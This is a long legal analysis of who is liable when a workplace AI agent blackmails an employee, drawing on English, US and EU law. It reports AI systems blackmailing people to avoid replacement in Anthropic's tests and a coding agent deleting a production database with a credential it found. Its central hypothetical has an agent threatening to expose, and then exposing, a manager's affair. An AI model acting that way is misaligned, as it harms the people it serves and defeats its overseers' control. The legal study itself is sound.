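Unlike a human clerk, an AI agent has no life outside work. It draws no salary and has no family to support, and any grudge it appears to hold comes from the model's training, its instructions and the mail it has read. This makes the question of motive awkward, as Anthropic's blackmail study shows. When the company's strategy conflicted with the model's instructions, a court could describe the blackmail as a misguided attempt to do the job. When the model faced only replacement, the same conduct looked more like self-preservation. It would be strange if an injured worker's compensation depended on which of these situations the prompt had described.

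A court could avoid the problem by treating everything the agent does as part of its job. That rule would be simple, and Dana would win. But it would make an employer liable for software in cases where it would not be liable for a person, so it could not be justified as treating the two alike. A better justification is that the employer chose to put the agent in the office and benefits from its work, while a worker like Dana can neither inspect the agent nor sensibly insure herself against it. That reasoning supports a form of strict liability, and the comparison with employees would add little to it.

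If an agent's instructions defined its job, an employer could forbid threats and then argue that any threat was outside the job. English law does not let employers escape liability for human employees this way. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had expressly forbidden it. The company was still liable because he was doing the driving it employed him to do, even though he did it badly.

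An agent's access may be a better guide to the scope of its job than its instructions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. While trying to fix a login problem, the agent found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the credential allowed the deletion and nothing required a second confirmation. Brinsa is a commentator and his account is secondhand, but he sensibly distinguishes what an agent's instructions permit from what its access makes possible. Dana's agent stayed within its job if its access defines that job. But access amounts to opportunity, and the Supreme Court held in the Morrisons case that opportunity is not enough to make an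 employer liable.

The approach in *Bushey* would probably work best for software. A court would ask whether threats and disclosures are a characteristic risk of giving an agent that much access and freedom. The parties would again argue about foreseeability, much as they would in a negligence claim, but Dana would not have to show that a reasonable employer would have acted differently.

### The plea that the AI acted alone

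An employer might deny vicarious liability and also argue that, because the agent acted by itself, nobody else caused the harm. Defendants have had little success with this argument so far.

The best-known attempt to shift responsibility to the AI itself came in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. The airline suggested, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, writing that it made no difference whether the information came "from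 a static page or a chatbot". He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including fees.

On that reasoning, the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, so the tribunal did not need to treat it as an employee. Dana could similarly argue that a message from her employer's system is her employer's message. The decision helps her only modestly, because it does not bind even Canadian courts and it concerned wrong information on which a customer relied, whereas she complains of a threat. HSF Kramer reports that the Taskforce, in its January draft, thought an English court would need more analysis before reaching the same result.

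Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can present evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity".

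The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became this section, found no example of a defendant who had won with such a defense, so the legislature was acting in advance. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Supporters stressed how little the bill did. One of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that it would not lighten a claimant's burden of proof.

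If Dana worked in California and could bring an ordinary civil claim there, the section would stop her employer from arguing that it was not responsible because the agent had acted on its own. Her employer could still argue that it had no reason to expect a threat of this kind and that the supplier was mostly to blame. It could therefore still use much of the evidence about the agent's independence to argue that the threat was unforeseeable. The section also creates no vicarious liability, so Dana would have to prove her employer's own fault, or an employee's, or find some other basis for liability.

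England has no such statute. In its January draft, the Taskforce suggested that when an AI system learns new behaviour, the learning could count as an intervening event that breaks the chain of causation from its developer, although it expected courts to be slow to reach that conclusion. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers, unsurprisingly objected. Its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), warned of a "justice gap" in which nobody would be liable to the injured person, and APIL is right about that consequence. The Taskforce's final statement leans firmly towards liability for foreseeable kinds of autonomous act.

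Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also unsympathetic to the plea. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he complained that human-sounding language about AI agents serves to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. When a tool does what someone told it to do, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" According to Brinsa, he added that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

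Ferguson's point is weaker where nobody gave the instruction, as in Dana's case. His remarks are not law, and the FTC Act does not let individuals sue. His record suggests that he would not hold a company liable for everything its AI does. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a tool's maker should not be liable merely because customers might misuse it. The speech still gives employers a practical reason to keep logs, because investigators will ask for them and an employer without them will struggle to show what it told its agent to do.

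### When an employee misuses the agent

The analysis is much simpler if a member of staff uses the agent to do harm. If a colleague asks the agent to find something compromising about Dana and send her a threat, a person has committed the wrong and the agent is only the means. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) confirm in *New tech, old law part 2* that the Taskforce's objection to vicarious liability does not apply in such a case.

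The human also supplies the intention that some laws require. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are badly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. A colleague who sends an agent into Dana's mailbox may meet that requirement, but an agent that goes there by itself does not.

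Dana would still have to connect the colleague's wrong with the colleague's job, and the result would depend heavily on the circumstances:

- Her line manager uses the agent to frighten her into dropping a complaint that would embarrass the department. He is managing staff, which is his job, and he may believe that he is protecting the business. The employer is at serious risk of liability.
- A former partner in another team uses it out of jealousy. This is close to Skelton's vendetta, and the employer would probably escape vicarious liability, even if the agent made the threat far easier to carry out.
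- An administrator gives the agent access to every mailbox because it saves time, and never tests it. She means no harm, but setting permissions is exactly what her employer pays her to do. If she was negligent and her negligence caused Dana's illness, the employer is liable for it.

On the present facts, Dana's best chance of establishing vicarious liability is through the careless administrator, since nobody told the agent to threaten her. She may not need to name the administrator. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient who left hospital with a useless hand after an operation won without showing which member of staff had been careless. Dana could also rely on vicarious liability for her claim under data protection law. In the Morrisons case, the Supreme Court took the view, without needing to decide the point, that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's breach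 of the Data Protection Act 1998.

A rule that leads claimants to look for a colleague to blame is somewhat unfair. *Operational Agency* warns that when an AI system fails, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. For example, an administrator who used the supplier's default settings under pressure from her managers might become the focus of a case about other people's decisions.

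There may also be no single employee at fault. One manager chose a reputable product, another approved the budget for a quick launch, and the administrator applied settings that her superiors had signed off. Each might have acted reasonably with the information available, although the organisation as a whole had put an untested agent in charge of everyone's mail. Vicarious liability requires at least one employee to have committed a complete wrong, and Dana cannot combine several people's blameless decisions to meet that requirement. She would have to argue that the employer had breached a duty of its own.

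## The employer's own duty to keep work safe

In England, an employer must take reasonable care to provide a safe place of work, safe equipment and a safe system of working. The organisation itself owes this duty, so Dana can sue without treating the agent as a wrongdoer or identifying a particular employee who was negligent. She must show that a reasonable employer would have managed the agent differently and that this would have prevented her illness.

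### What a careful employer would do

In *Dean Ward & Anor v BCA Automotive Ltd* (2026), the High Court restated the usual test from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). An employer must take "positive thought" for its workers' safety in light of what it knows or ought to know. It must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost and effectiveness of precautions. It must also keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge, and it may have to take greater precautions if it knows more about a risk than most employers do. A bank with its own AI researchers would therefore face a stricter standard than a dental practice that bought the same agent.

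Dean Ward drove car transporters and broke his elbow when he fell from a model that was fairly new to him. His employer had not assessed that model separately, because its safety manager thought the risks were the same on every transporter. The judge held that a prudent employer would have assessed it, since a change in design can make a familiar method unsafe. But failing to do so was not in itself a breach of duty. The company already had a safe method for climbing down and had trained Ward in it.

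An employer that treats an agent as a routine software upgrade makes the same mistake as the safety manager. Ignoring a supplier's change of model is the same mistake, because the models behaved very differently in the blackmail tests. But Dana would gain little by proving only that nobody had assessed the agent. She would also have to say what an assessment would have revealed and which precaution would have followed.

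Her argument about the choice of agent is fairly weak if the employer bought a well-known product. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that failing to investigate an AI system before using it is likely to be a breach of duty, particularly if the system is new or its provider untested. That comment concerns professionals who serve clients, but an employer also exposes other people to a system they did not choose. The employer could at least ask the supplier which model the agent runs on, what tests for misconduct have found and how to stop the agent. It could also run the agent for a week on invented mailboxes containing a planted secret. Finding no misconduct would not prove much, because models sometimes recognise tests, but the employer would have taken some care.

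Dana has a better argument based on the agent's permissions. Even if the employer needed the agent to search every mailbox, requiring approval for messages about staff would have been a small burden.

Supervision of the agent has to work in practice. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953), the House of Lords held that an employer must lay down a reasonably safe system even if its workers are experienced enough to devise their own. An employer therefore can't just tell managers to use their judgement about the agent. If the employer knows managers approve every message within two seconds, the approval step offers little protection.

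The employer's position is worst if Dana reported the threat and its managers left the agent running. They would have known what the agent was doing to her, and they could have revoked its access in minutes. The disclosure to her colleagues would then have resulted from the managers' decision, or from their failure to make one.

A careful employer may still have a complete defence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier instead. An employer that chose, tested, limited and monitored its agent sensibly could also argue that it did not breach its duty.

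### A duty that the employer cannot hand over

An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is non-delegable. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal Co v English* (1938), mine owners had left safety to a qualified manager, and the House of Lords held that appointing a competent person did not discharge their duty. The owners were liable if the work of keeping employees safe was done carelessly, no matter who did it.

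According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the duty covers, even if that party was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. This is the most helpful passage in the statement for Dana, but it is also one of the least tested, because the consultation draft did not discuss non-delegable duties, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out.

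The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor, and the court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption described this as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully. It goes further than a duty to be careful oneself but does not guarantee safety. One of the features he listed is that the third party "has been negligent" in performing the very function the defendant handed over.

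The Taskforce's view is easy to reconcile with *Woodland* if somebody in the supply chain was careless. Suppose the supplier carelessly shipped the agent with a broken approval step. The employer would be liable for that carelessness, even if it could not have discovered the fault, provided the supplier was performing part of the employer's duty to Dana. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin understand non-delegable duties in this way, and the Taskforce's example of a hospital with a defective diagnostic tool fits this reading.

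If the employer, the supplier and the developer were all careful, *Woodland* helps Dana much less. The agent cannot be negligent in law, because it owes nobody a duty. She could cite Lord Browne-Wilkinson's remark in an earlier case that a hospital may be liable for negligent acts by staff who owe the patient no duty of their own. A court could then compare the agent's conduct with that expected of a careful human doing the same work. But that would make the employer strictly liable for the agent's bad output, and Lord Sumption warned against letting this exception displace the ordinary rule that negligence requires fault. An English court would probably not go that far.

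Dana must also show that the employer had handed part of its safety duty to someone else, rather than just bought a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool with a hidden manufacturing flaw injured a worker. The House of Lords held that his employer had met its duty by buying the tool from a reputable supplier, even though the manufacturer had been negligent. An agent that assigns shifts or handles safety complaints performs part of the employer's own function. One that handles internal correspondence looks more like a tool, although Dana could argue that control over everybody's messages is part of the system of work.

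### Defective equipment

Parliament reversed *Davie* with the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*. If a defect in equipment provided for the employer's business injures an employee, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. Personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. An employer cannot contract out of this liability. Dana would need to prove that the supplier or developer was at fault, but not that her employer should have discovered the defect.

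It is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as equipment. The Act provides only that equipment "includes any plant and machinery, vehicle, aircraft and clothing". In *Coltman v Bibby Tankers* (1988), Lord Oliver read the term to include a large ship and said it covered "every article of whatever kind" that an employer furnishes for its business. The House of Lords later applied the Act to a flagstone.

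The County Court at Bristol took a more cautious approach in *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025). A solicitor injured her head when a door handle came off in her hand at her firm's offices, and she claimed under the Act. The judge thought Parliament had not meant to stretch "equipment" beyond its ordinary meaning, and could not read "plant and machinery" as covering an office door. *Defining "equipment" under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* (Jackson and Ascough, 2025) calls the decision one of very few on the question.

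Software is a better candidate than a door in that staff use it to produce the employer's work. But an agent running on a supplier's server is hardly an "article" in the ordinary sense. The Act protects workers who would otherwise have to pursue a distant manufacturer, and that purpose favours Dana. Her argument is worth making, though a court might reject it.

### Psychiatric injury in England

Dana's illness raises another difficulty. In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), the Court of Appeal heard employers' appeals against damages awarded to four employees who had become ill from stress at work. Three of the appeals succeeded. The court held that a claim fails at the outset unless the employer could reasonably have foreseen that the particular employee might suffer an injury to health, and not only stress.

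An employer can usually assume that an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular problem. The signs of impending illness must be plain enough for any reasonable employer to realise it should act. Penelope Hatton, a French teacher, lost because her workload was normal and she had blamed a long absence on her son's illness. Olwen Jones, an administrative assistant, kept her damages because her employer had acknowledged that it was gambling on one person to do the work of two or three, and she had complained repeatedly, once in a five-page document.

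The Society of Radiographers' *Managing stress in the workplace* records that the third losing employee, Leon Barber, later won in the House of Lords, although the Lords endorsed the Court of Appeal's general guidance. Employment Law Worldview's *UK High Court gives useful recap on liability for stress-induced psychiatric illness* describes a later claim by a B&Q store manager. B&Q accepted that his work had made him ill, but he still had to prove that the company could have foreseen the illness.

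Dana's claim fails if *Hatton* is applied strictly, because she was a healthy manager who had given no sign that she might become ill. Evidence that agents sometimes blackmail people does not show that her employer should have expected her to develop depression.

However, the guidance in *Hatton* concerns stress from the work an employee is required to do, and being blackmailed was not part of Dana's work. In *Melville v Home Office* (2005), a prison officer became ill after his job required him to deal with the bodies of prisoners who had killed themselves. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim, although he had shown no earlier signs of illness, because the Home Office already knew that such work could cause psychiatric injury. If Dana's employer had a risk assessment that mentioned psychological harm from the agent, she could make much the same argument. Press reports about misbehaving agents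 would be weaker evidence that the employer knew of the risk.

The employer would cite *Yapp v Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2014). The Court of Appeal accepted that the government had unfairly removed a High Commissioner from his post, but held that the depression he developed as a result was not foreseeable, because people do not usually become mentally ill after one setback at work, even a serious one. Dana can answer that a threat to expose someone's private life is meant to frighten them, and that a reasonable person would expect it to do more damage than an unfair personnel decision. The point is open, and much would depend on the medical evidence.

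Dana has a much stronger claim if she told her employer about the threat and said it was making her ill. In *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1995), a social work manager could not recover damages for his first breakdown, which his employer had no reason to expect. He did recover damages for his second, which came after the council failed to provide the help it had promised on his return. Similarly, Dana's employer might not be liable for the effect of the first message but could be liable for the effect of the disclosure.

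A confidential counselling service should not protect an employer whose agent is threatening people, although *Hatton* also suggests that an employer with such a service is unlikely to be in breach. The Court of Appeal held in *Intel Corporation (UK) v Daw* (2007) that a counselling service did not excuse managers who had failed to reduce an excessive workload. The same reasoning should apply to an agent's threats, because a counsellor can't switch off the agent.

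Finally, to prove causation, Dana needs to show only that the employer's breach materially contributed to her depression, not that it was the sole cause. But if the strain of the affair also contributed, and a court can separate the causes, the employer pays only for its share of the harm. The court may also reduce the award if she would probably have become ill anyway.

### Why American workers usually cannot sue the employer

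In the United States, workers' compensation would probably bar Dana from suing her employer for negligence. Employees give up that right in return for medical costs and part of their lost wages, which they receive without proving fault. The scheme pays nothing for pain or humiliation as such. Texas is unusual in letting private employers opt out, but those that do can face ordinary negligence claims.

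The states differ widely over mental injury that follows no physical injury:

- Florida's statute excludes a mental injury due only to stress, fright or excitement. Dana would probably receive nothing for her depression.
- California covers a diagnosed psychiatric disorder if events at work were the predominant cause, meaning more than half of all causes combined. The employee must usually have worked for the employer for at least six months. Dana's employer would point to the strain of the affair.
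- In New York, *Wolfe v Sibley, Lindsay & Curr Co* (1975) allowed compensation for a secretary who developed severe depression after finding her boss dead by suicide. A sudden psychological shock can therefore qualify without any physical injury.

A worker whose injury isn't covered by the compensation scheme may argue that the bar on suing her employer doesn't apply either. Courts disagree about this, so she could be left unable to claim compensation or to sue.

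Most states let an employee sue if the employer intended the injury, but they interpret this exception narrowly. Many require a deliberate purpose to injure, which nobody at Dana's employer had. In California, even deliberate mistreatment can fall outside the exception. In *Cole v Fair Oaks Fire Protection District* (1987), the state's Supreme Court held that workers' compensation was the only remedy for a firefighter who had a disabling stroke after an alleged campaign of harassment by a superior. Workers' compensation generally doesn't block claims under harassment and discrimination statutes.

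New Jersey is somewhat more generous, because it treats an injury as intentional if the employer knew it was substantially certain to happen. In *Laidlow v Hariton Machinery* (2002), an employer had tied back the safety guard on a rolling mill for years, lowering it only when inspectors came. The state's Supreme Court let the injured operator sue. Ohio law presumes an intent to injure if an employer deliberately removes an equipment safety guard and an injury results, though the employer can rebut this.

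An employer that switched on an approval step only for audits would look a lot like the one in *Laidlow*, but the step probably doesn't count as a safety guard. Ohio's Supreme Court has defined a guard as a device that shields the operator from a dangerous part of the equipment, which hardly describes a prompt on a screen. Dana would also struggle to prove substantial certainty. Even the 96% blackmail rate came from a scenario with no harmless way out, so it does not show that a threat was nearly certain in an ordinary office.

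Workers' compensation shields the employer, and usually colleagues, from lawsuits, but not the companies that made the agent. An American worker who wants full damages therefore has a strong reason to sue the supplier or developer, as workers injured by machines have long sued manufacturers. This is true even if the employer was mostly to blame, for instance for ignoring the supplier's instructions. If the employer built the agent in-house, the worker may be able to sue only the developer of the underlying model.

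Germany and South Africa have similar rules. German accident insurance largely replaces an employee's claim for personal injury unless the employer acted intentionally. South Africa's compensation statute also bars claims against the employer for occupational injuries. However, in *MEC for Health, Free State v DN* (2014), the Supreme Court of Appeal allowed a doctor to sue after an intruder raped her at the hospital where she worked, because the attack did not arise out of her employment. An employee could try to argue that blackmail also falls outside the scheme, but that argument is harder to make when the threat comes from the employer's own system.

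### Workplace safety law

Safety regulators can order changes or prosecute an employer even if the worker cannot sue. Their rules also help define what a careful employer would do.

| Jurisdiction | Main duty | Can a worker sue for the breach itself? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Protect employees' health, safety and welfare so far as reasonably practicable, and assess risks | Generally no |
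| European Union | Ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to work | Depends on national law |
| United States | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm | No |
| South Africa | Provide a working environment without risk to health, as far as reasonably practicable | Usually no, because of the compensation scheme |

British employees used to be able to sue over a breach of many safety regulations. According to DAC Beachcroft, such a breach no longer creates civil liability by itself for accidents since 1 October 2013. Dana can still use the regulations as evidence of what her employer should have done, as Ward did.

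The EU's duty comes from a 1989 directive, which also requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive does not require countries to make employers liable without fault, although the duty sounds absolute. A newer directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires digital labour platforms to assess the psychosocial risks of their automated monitoring and decision systems. It covers couriers and other platform workers, so an office manager like Dana could not rely on it.

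American safety law fits her case poorly because its general duty concerns death and serious physical harm. South Africa's duty covers health more broadly. Labour Guide says this includes giving employees the information, training and supervision they need, but notes that an employer cannot inspect an AI system for wear as it would a machine. Whether an employer has done what is reasonably practicable will therefore depend largely on how it limits the system's access and monitors it.

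### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places special duties on deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those intended for recruitment and for decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal. They also include systems intended to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour.

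Whether a system is on that list depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A general office agent is not on the list just because it runs in a workplace. Dana's agent handled correspondence, so it was probably not high-risk. The blackmail would not change this, because nobody intended the agent to judge or discipline her.

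The same product could become high-risk if a manager asks it each month which employees answer mail too slowly and uses the answers in appraisals. An employer that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can become its "provider" under the Act and take on the heavier duties of a company that sells such systems. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that builds a profile of each employee's reliability from their mail would therefore probably not qualify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

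Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it. Logs and an overseer with authority would have helped Dana considerably.

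These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An employee harmed in 2026 can cite Article 26 as a description of good practice, but the employer can reply that lawmakers deliberately gave employers more time.

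The Act also gives injured people no general right to damages, so a worker would need to base a claim for the breach on national law. German law, for example, allows damages for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, but German courts have not yet settled whether Article 26 is such a statute. The Act does not apply to a British employer unless it uses the agent in the EU or the agent's output is used there, for instance by staff in Dublin.

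### If the worker resigns

Dana resigned, so she has to show that her departure counts as a dismissal, which English law calls constructive dismissal. Under *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1978), the employer must have committed a serious breach of the employment contract, and the employee must resign because of it without waiting so long that she appears to accept it.

Dana would probably rely on the implied term of mutual trust and confidence. In *Malik v BCCI* (1997), the House of Lords held that an employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, behave in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage that trust. The employer need not intend the damage, so this claim is easier for Dana than one that requires a deliberate wrong. She also does not have to prove that her illness was foreseeable.

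The conduct must still be the employer's. A tribunal might treat a message from the employer's own system as the employer's conduct, or it might look to the decision to give the agent so much access. If Dana complained and got no proper response, she has a simpler argument, because employers must give staff a reasonable opportunity to have grievances dealt with. Once the breach is serious enough, a later apology does not cure it. In *Buckland v Bournemouth University* (2010), a professor resigned after colleagues had his students' papers re-marked without his knowledge, and he won even though an inquiry had since vindicated him.

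A constructive dismissal can be fair, but an employer would struggle to justify this one. An employee normally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but this falls to six months on 1 January 2027. Compensation covers lost pay and benefits but not injured feelings. Dana can claim separately for her depression, because the House of Lords held in *Eastwood v Magnox Electric* (2004) that an employee may sue for an illness the employer wrongfully caused before the dismissal. She would have to bring that claim in the ordinary courts and meet the tests for psychiatric injury.

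American law gives Dana less protection. Most employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, and they can sue over a forced resignation only if dismissing them would have been unlawful, for example as retaliation for a protected complaint. California also requires that the employer intentionally created or knowingly permitted the intolerable conditions. Its Supreme Court held in *Turner v Anheuser-Busch* (1994) that the employer must actually have known about them. If Dana left without telling anyone about the threat, her employer could argue that no one else at the company knew what its software had done.

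## Harassment, threats and retaliation that no human intended

Under harassment law, victims can get compensation for fear and humiliation even if they don't become ill. The test is often how the conduct affected the victim, so Dana may not need to show that anyone meant to hurt her. However, the discrimination statutes cover only harassment connected with a characteristic such as sex or race, and they are worded as if the harasser is a person.

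### The link to a protected characteristic

Section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which applies in Great Britain, defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic. The conduct must also have the purpose or effect of violating the victim's dignity or creating an intimidating, humiliating or offensive environment. Because the effect alone is enough, an AI agent's threat related to a protected characteristic could qualify even if no human intended it. To decide whether conduct had that effect, a tribunal considers how the victim perceived it and whether her reaction was reasonable.

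The protected characteristics for this kind of harassment are age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* confirm that marriage is excluded, so Dana cannot argue that a threat about an affair relates to her marriage. The agent used the affair because it gave leverage over her, and it would presumably have used a man's affair in the same way, since the victim in Anthropic's tests was a man.

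A bare threat of exposure therefore probably falls outside section 26. Small changes to the facts could bring it back in:

- The affair is with a woman, and the agent threatens to reveal that Dana is bisexual. In *Grant v HM Land Registry* (2011), a man lost a similar claim after a manager told his new colleagues he was gay, largely because he had already come out at his previous office. Dana had told nobody.
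- The agent writes that people will think badly of a mother who behaves like this. That remark relates to her sex.
- The agent finds a hospital letter instead of the affair and threatens to disclose her illness. If the illness amounts to a disability, the threat relates to it.
- The message quotes explicit passages from her mail. Section 26 separately covers unwanted conduct of a sexual nature, though a tribunal might hesitate if the message merely mentioned that the affair existed.

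If Dana proved the link, a tribunal could compensate her for injured feelings, and she might not have to show that her depression was foreseeable, which was a serious obstacle in negligence. In *Essa v Laing* (2004), the Court of Appeal allowed a construction worker to recover for depression caused by racist abuse without proving foreseeability. The abuse was deliberate, so an employer could argue that the decision does not extend to a threat that no human intended.

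### Can software be a "third party"?

An employer is liable under the Act for harassment by its staff in the course of their work, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. British law long gave workers much less protection against harassment by outsiders. In *Burton v De Vere Hotels* (1996), two waitresses won a claim against a hotel after the comedian Bernard Manning directed racist and sexist jokes at them, but the House of Lords later disapproved the decision. Parliament repealed a limited statutory rule on harassment by outsiders in 2013.

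A broader rule, section 21 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, came into force on 30 October 2026. Under it, an employer must not permit a third party to harass an employee. The employer permits harassment if it happens in the course of the employee's work and the employer failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. This would suit Dana, because the case would centre on the employer's precautions. But the section defines a third party as "a person" other than the employer or one of its employees. In British statutes, "person" normally includes companies, but nothing extends it to software.

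The examples in official descriptions of the rule are also people. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026) mentions bus passengers, diners and shop customers. Acas' *Third party harassment*, guidance from the public body that advises on employment disputes, adds contractors, patients and members of the public. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has yet to publish more specific guidance. That guidance could address AI agents, but it cannot change the definition.

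While the legislation was still a bill, a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers would make employers accountable for content from their AI systems, "including harassment by those systems". In her answer of 20 October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), Baroness Smith of Malvern described the third-party rule and said that courts and tribunals would decide each case on its circumstances. She did not say that software could be a third party, and ministers did not change the definition to include it. Her answer does not rule out a claim by Dana, but it gives Dana no new argument.

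Section 21 would still cover some harassment that involves AI. If a customer tells his own agent to send racist messages to a call-centre worker, the harasser is the customer, a person outside the employer's organisation, and the agent is only his tool. The worker's employer would need to have taken reasonable steps, such as blocking the sender.

The supplier is also a legal person, so Dana could try to name it as the third party. According to *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* (2025), an article by the Leeds law firm Wrigleys, a harassment claim against the supplier is unlikely to succeed because supplying a tool is not itself the unwanted conduct. This is convincing if the supplier sold the agent and had no further role, but less so if it ran the agent on its own servers, received reports of threats and let them continue.

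### The message as the employer's own conduct

Dana has a more promising argument that avoids the third-party rule. Section 40 of the Equality Act prohibits an employer from harassing its own employees. The employer's system sent the threat under authority the employer had given it, so she could argue that the employer sent it.

Wrigleys doubt that an AI agent's message can count as harassment under the law's present wording unless a member of staff approved it. They think harassment requires conduct by a person, and suggest that health and safety law may fit an autonomous agent better. But one of the questions they list for future cases is whether the agent's conduct can be attributed to the employer.

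The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the law would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say, more cautiously, that an organisation may be liable if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. An internal agent with a company email address and the job of writing to staff seems to meet that description. This reasoning gives Dana some support, but like the Air Canada decision, it concerns false statements rather than threats.

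*Ferguson v British Gas Trading* (2009) is closer to her case. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but its computers kept sending her bills and threats to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. The company argued in part that she should have taken computer-generated letters less seriously than letters from a person. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, pointing out that people had programmed the computer and that the system belonged to British Gas, and refused to strike out her claim.

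Ferguson sued under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, which does not require a protected characteristic. The Act matters to Dana because Britain has no single statute on workplace bullying, as the HR professional body CIPD explains. An employer can be vicariously liable under the Act for an employee's course of conduct, according to Brightmine, an HR information service. The conduct must happen on at least two occasions, be serious enough to count as oppressive, and come from someone who knows or ought to know that it amounts to harassment. The threat and the disclosure could count as two occasions. A court can award damages for anxiety, and under *Jones v Ruth* (2011) the victim does not have to prove that her illness was foreseeable.

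This is probably Dana's best harassment claim in England, but it is untested. British Gas had set up its computer to send such letters, whereas Dana's employer never planned a threat. The employer would also argue that nobody at the company had the information the agent had, so nobody ought to have realised that it was harassing her. That argument fails if she reported the threat before the agent carried it out.

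A tribunal might hesitate to treat every message an AI agent sends as the employer's own act, because the "all reasonable steps" defence applies to the acts of employees and not to the employer's own acts. An employer could then have a defence when a human manager harassed Dana but none when its software did. A tribunal could avoid this result by treating messages as the employer's own acts only when the agent performs a management function, such as allocating shifts or issuing warnings. Dana's agent might not qualify, because it handled correspondence.

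### Hostile environments in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute against discrimination at work. Judge Readler's opinion in *Bivens v. Zep, Inc.* (2025) sets out what a worker must prove in a hostile environment claim. She must belong to a protected group and have suffered unwelcome harassment based on her sex or another protected characteristic. The harassment must have interfered unreasonably with her work, and the employer must be responsible for it. Courts generally require the harassment to be severe or pervasive. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court stressed that Title VII is not a general code of civility, so a claim over a blackmail threat unrelated to a protected characteristic fails for much the same reason as in Britain.

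If Dana could connect the threat with her sex, the employer's responsibility would depend on who the harasser was.

| Harasser | When the employer is liable |
|---|---|
| Owner or very senior officer | Automatically, because the law treats this person as the company |
| Supervisor who takes a "tangible employment action", such as a demotion | Automatically |
| Supervisor who takes no such action | Unless the employer proves a defence |
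| Co-worker | If the employer was negligent in allowing the harassment |
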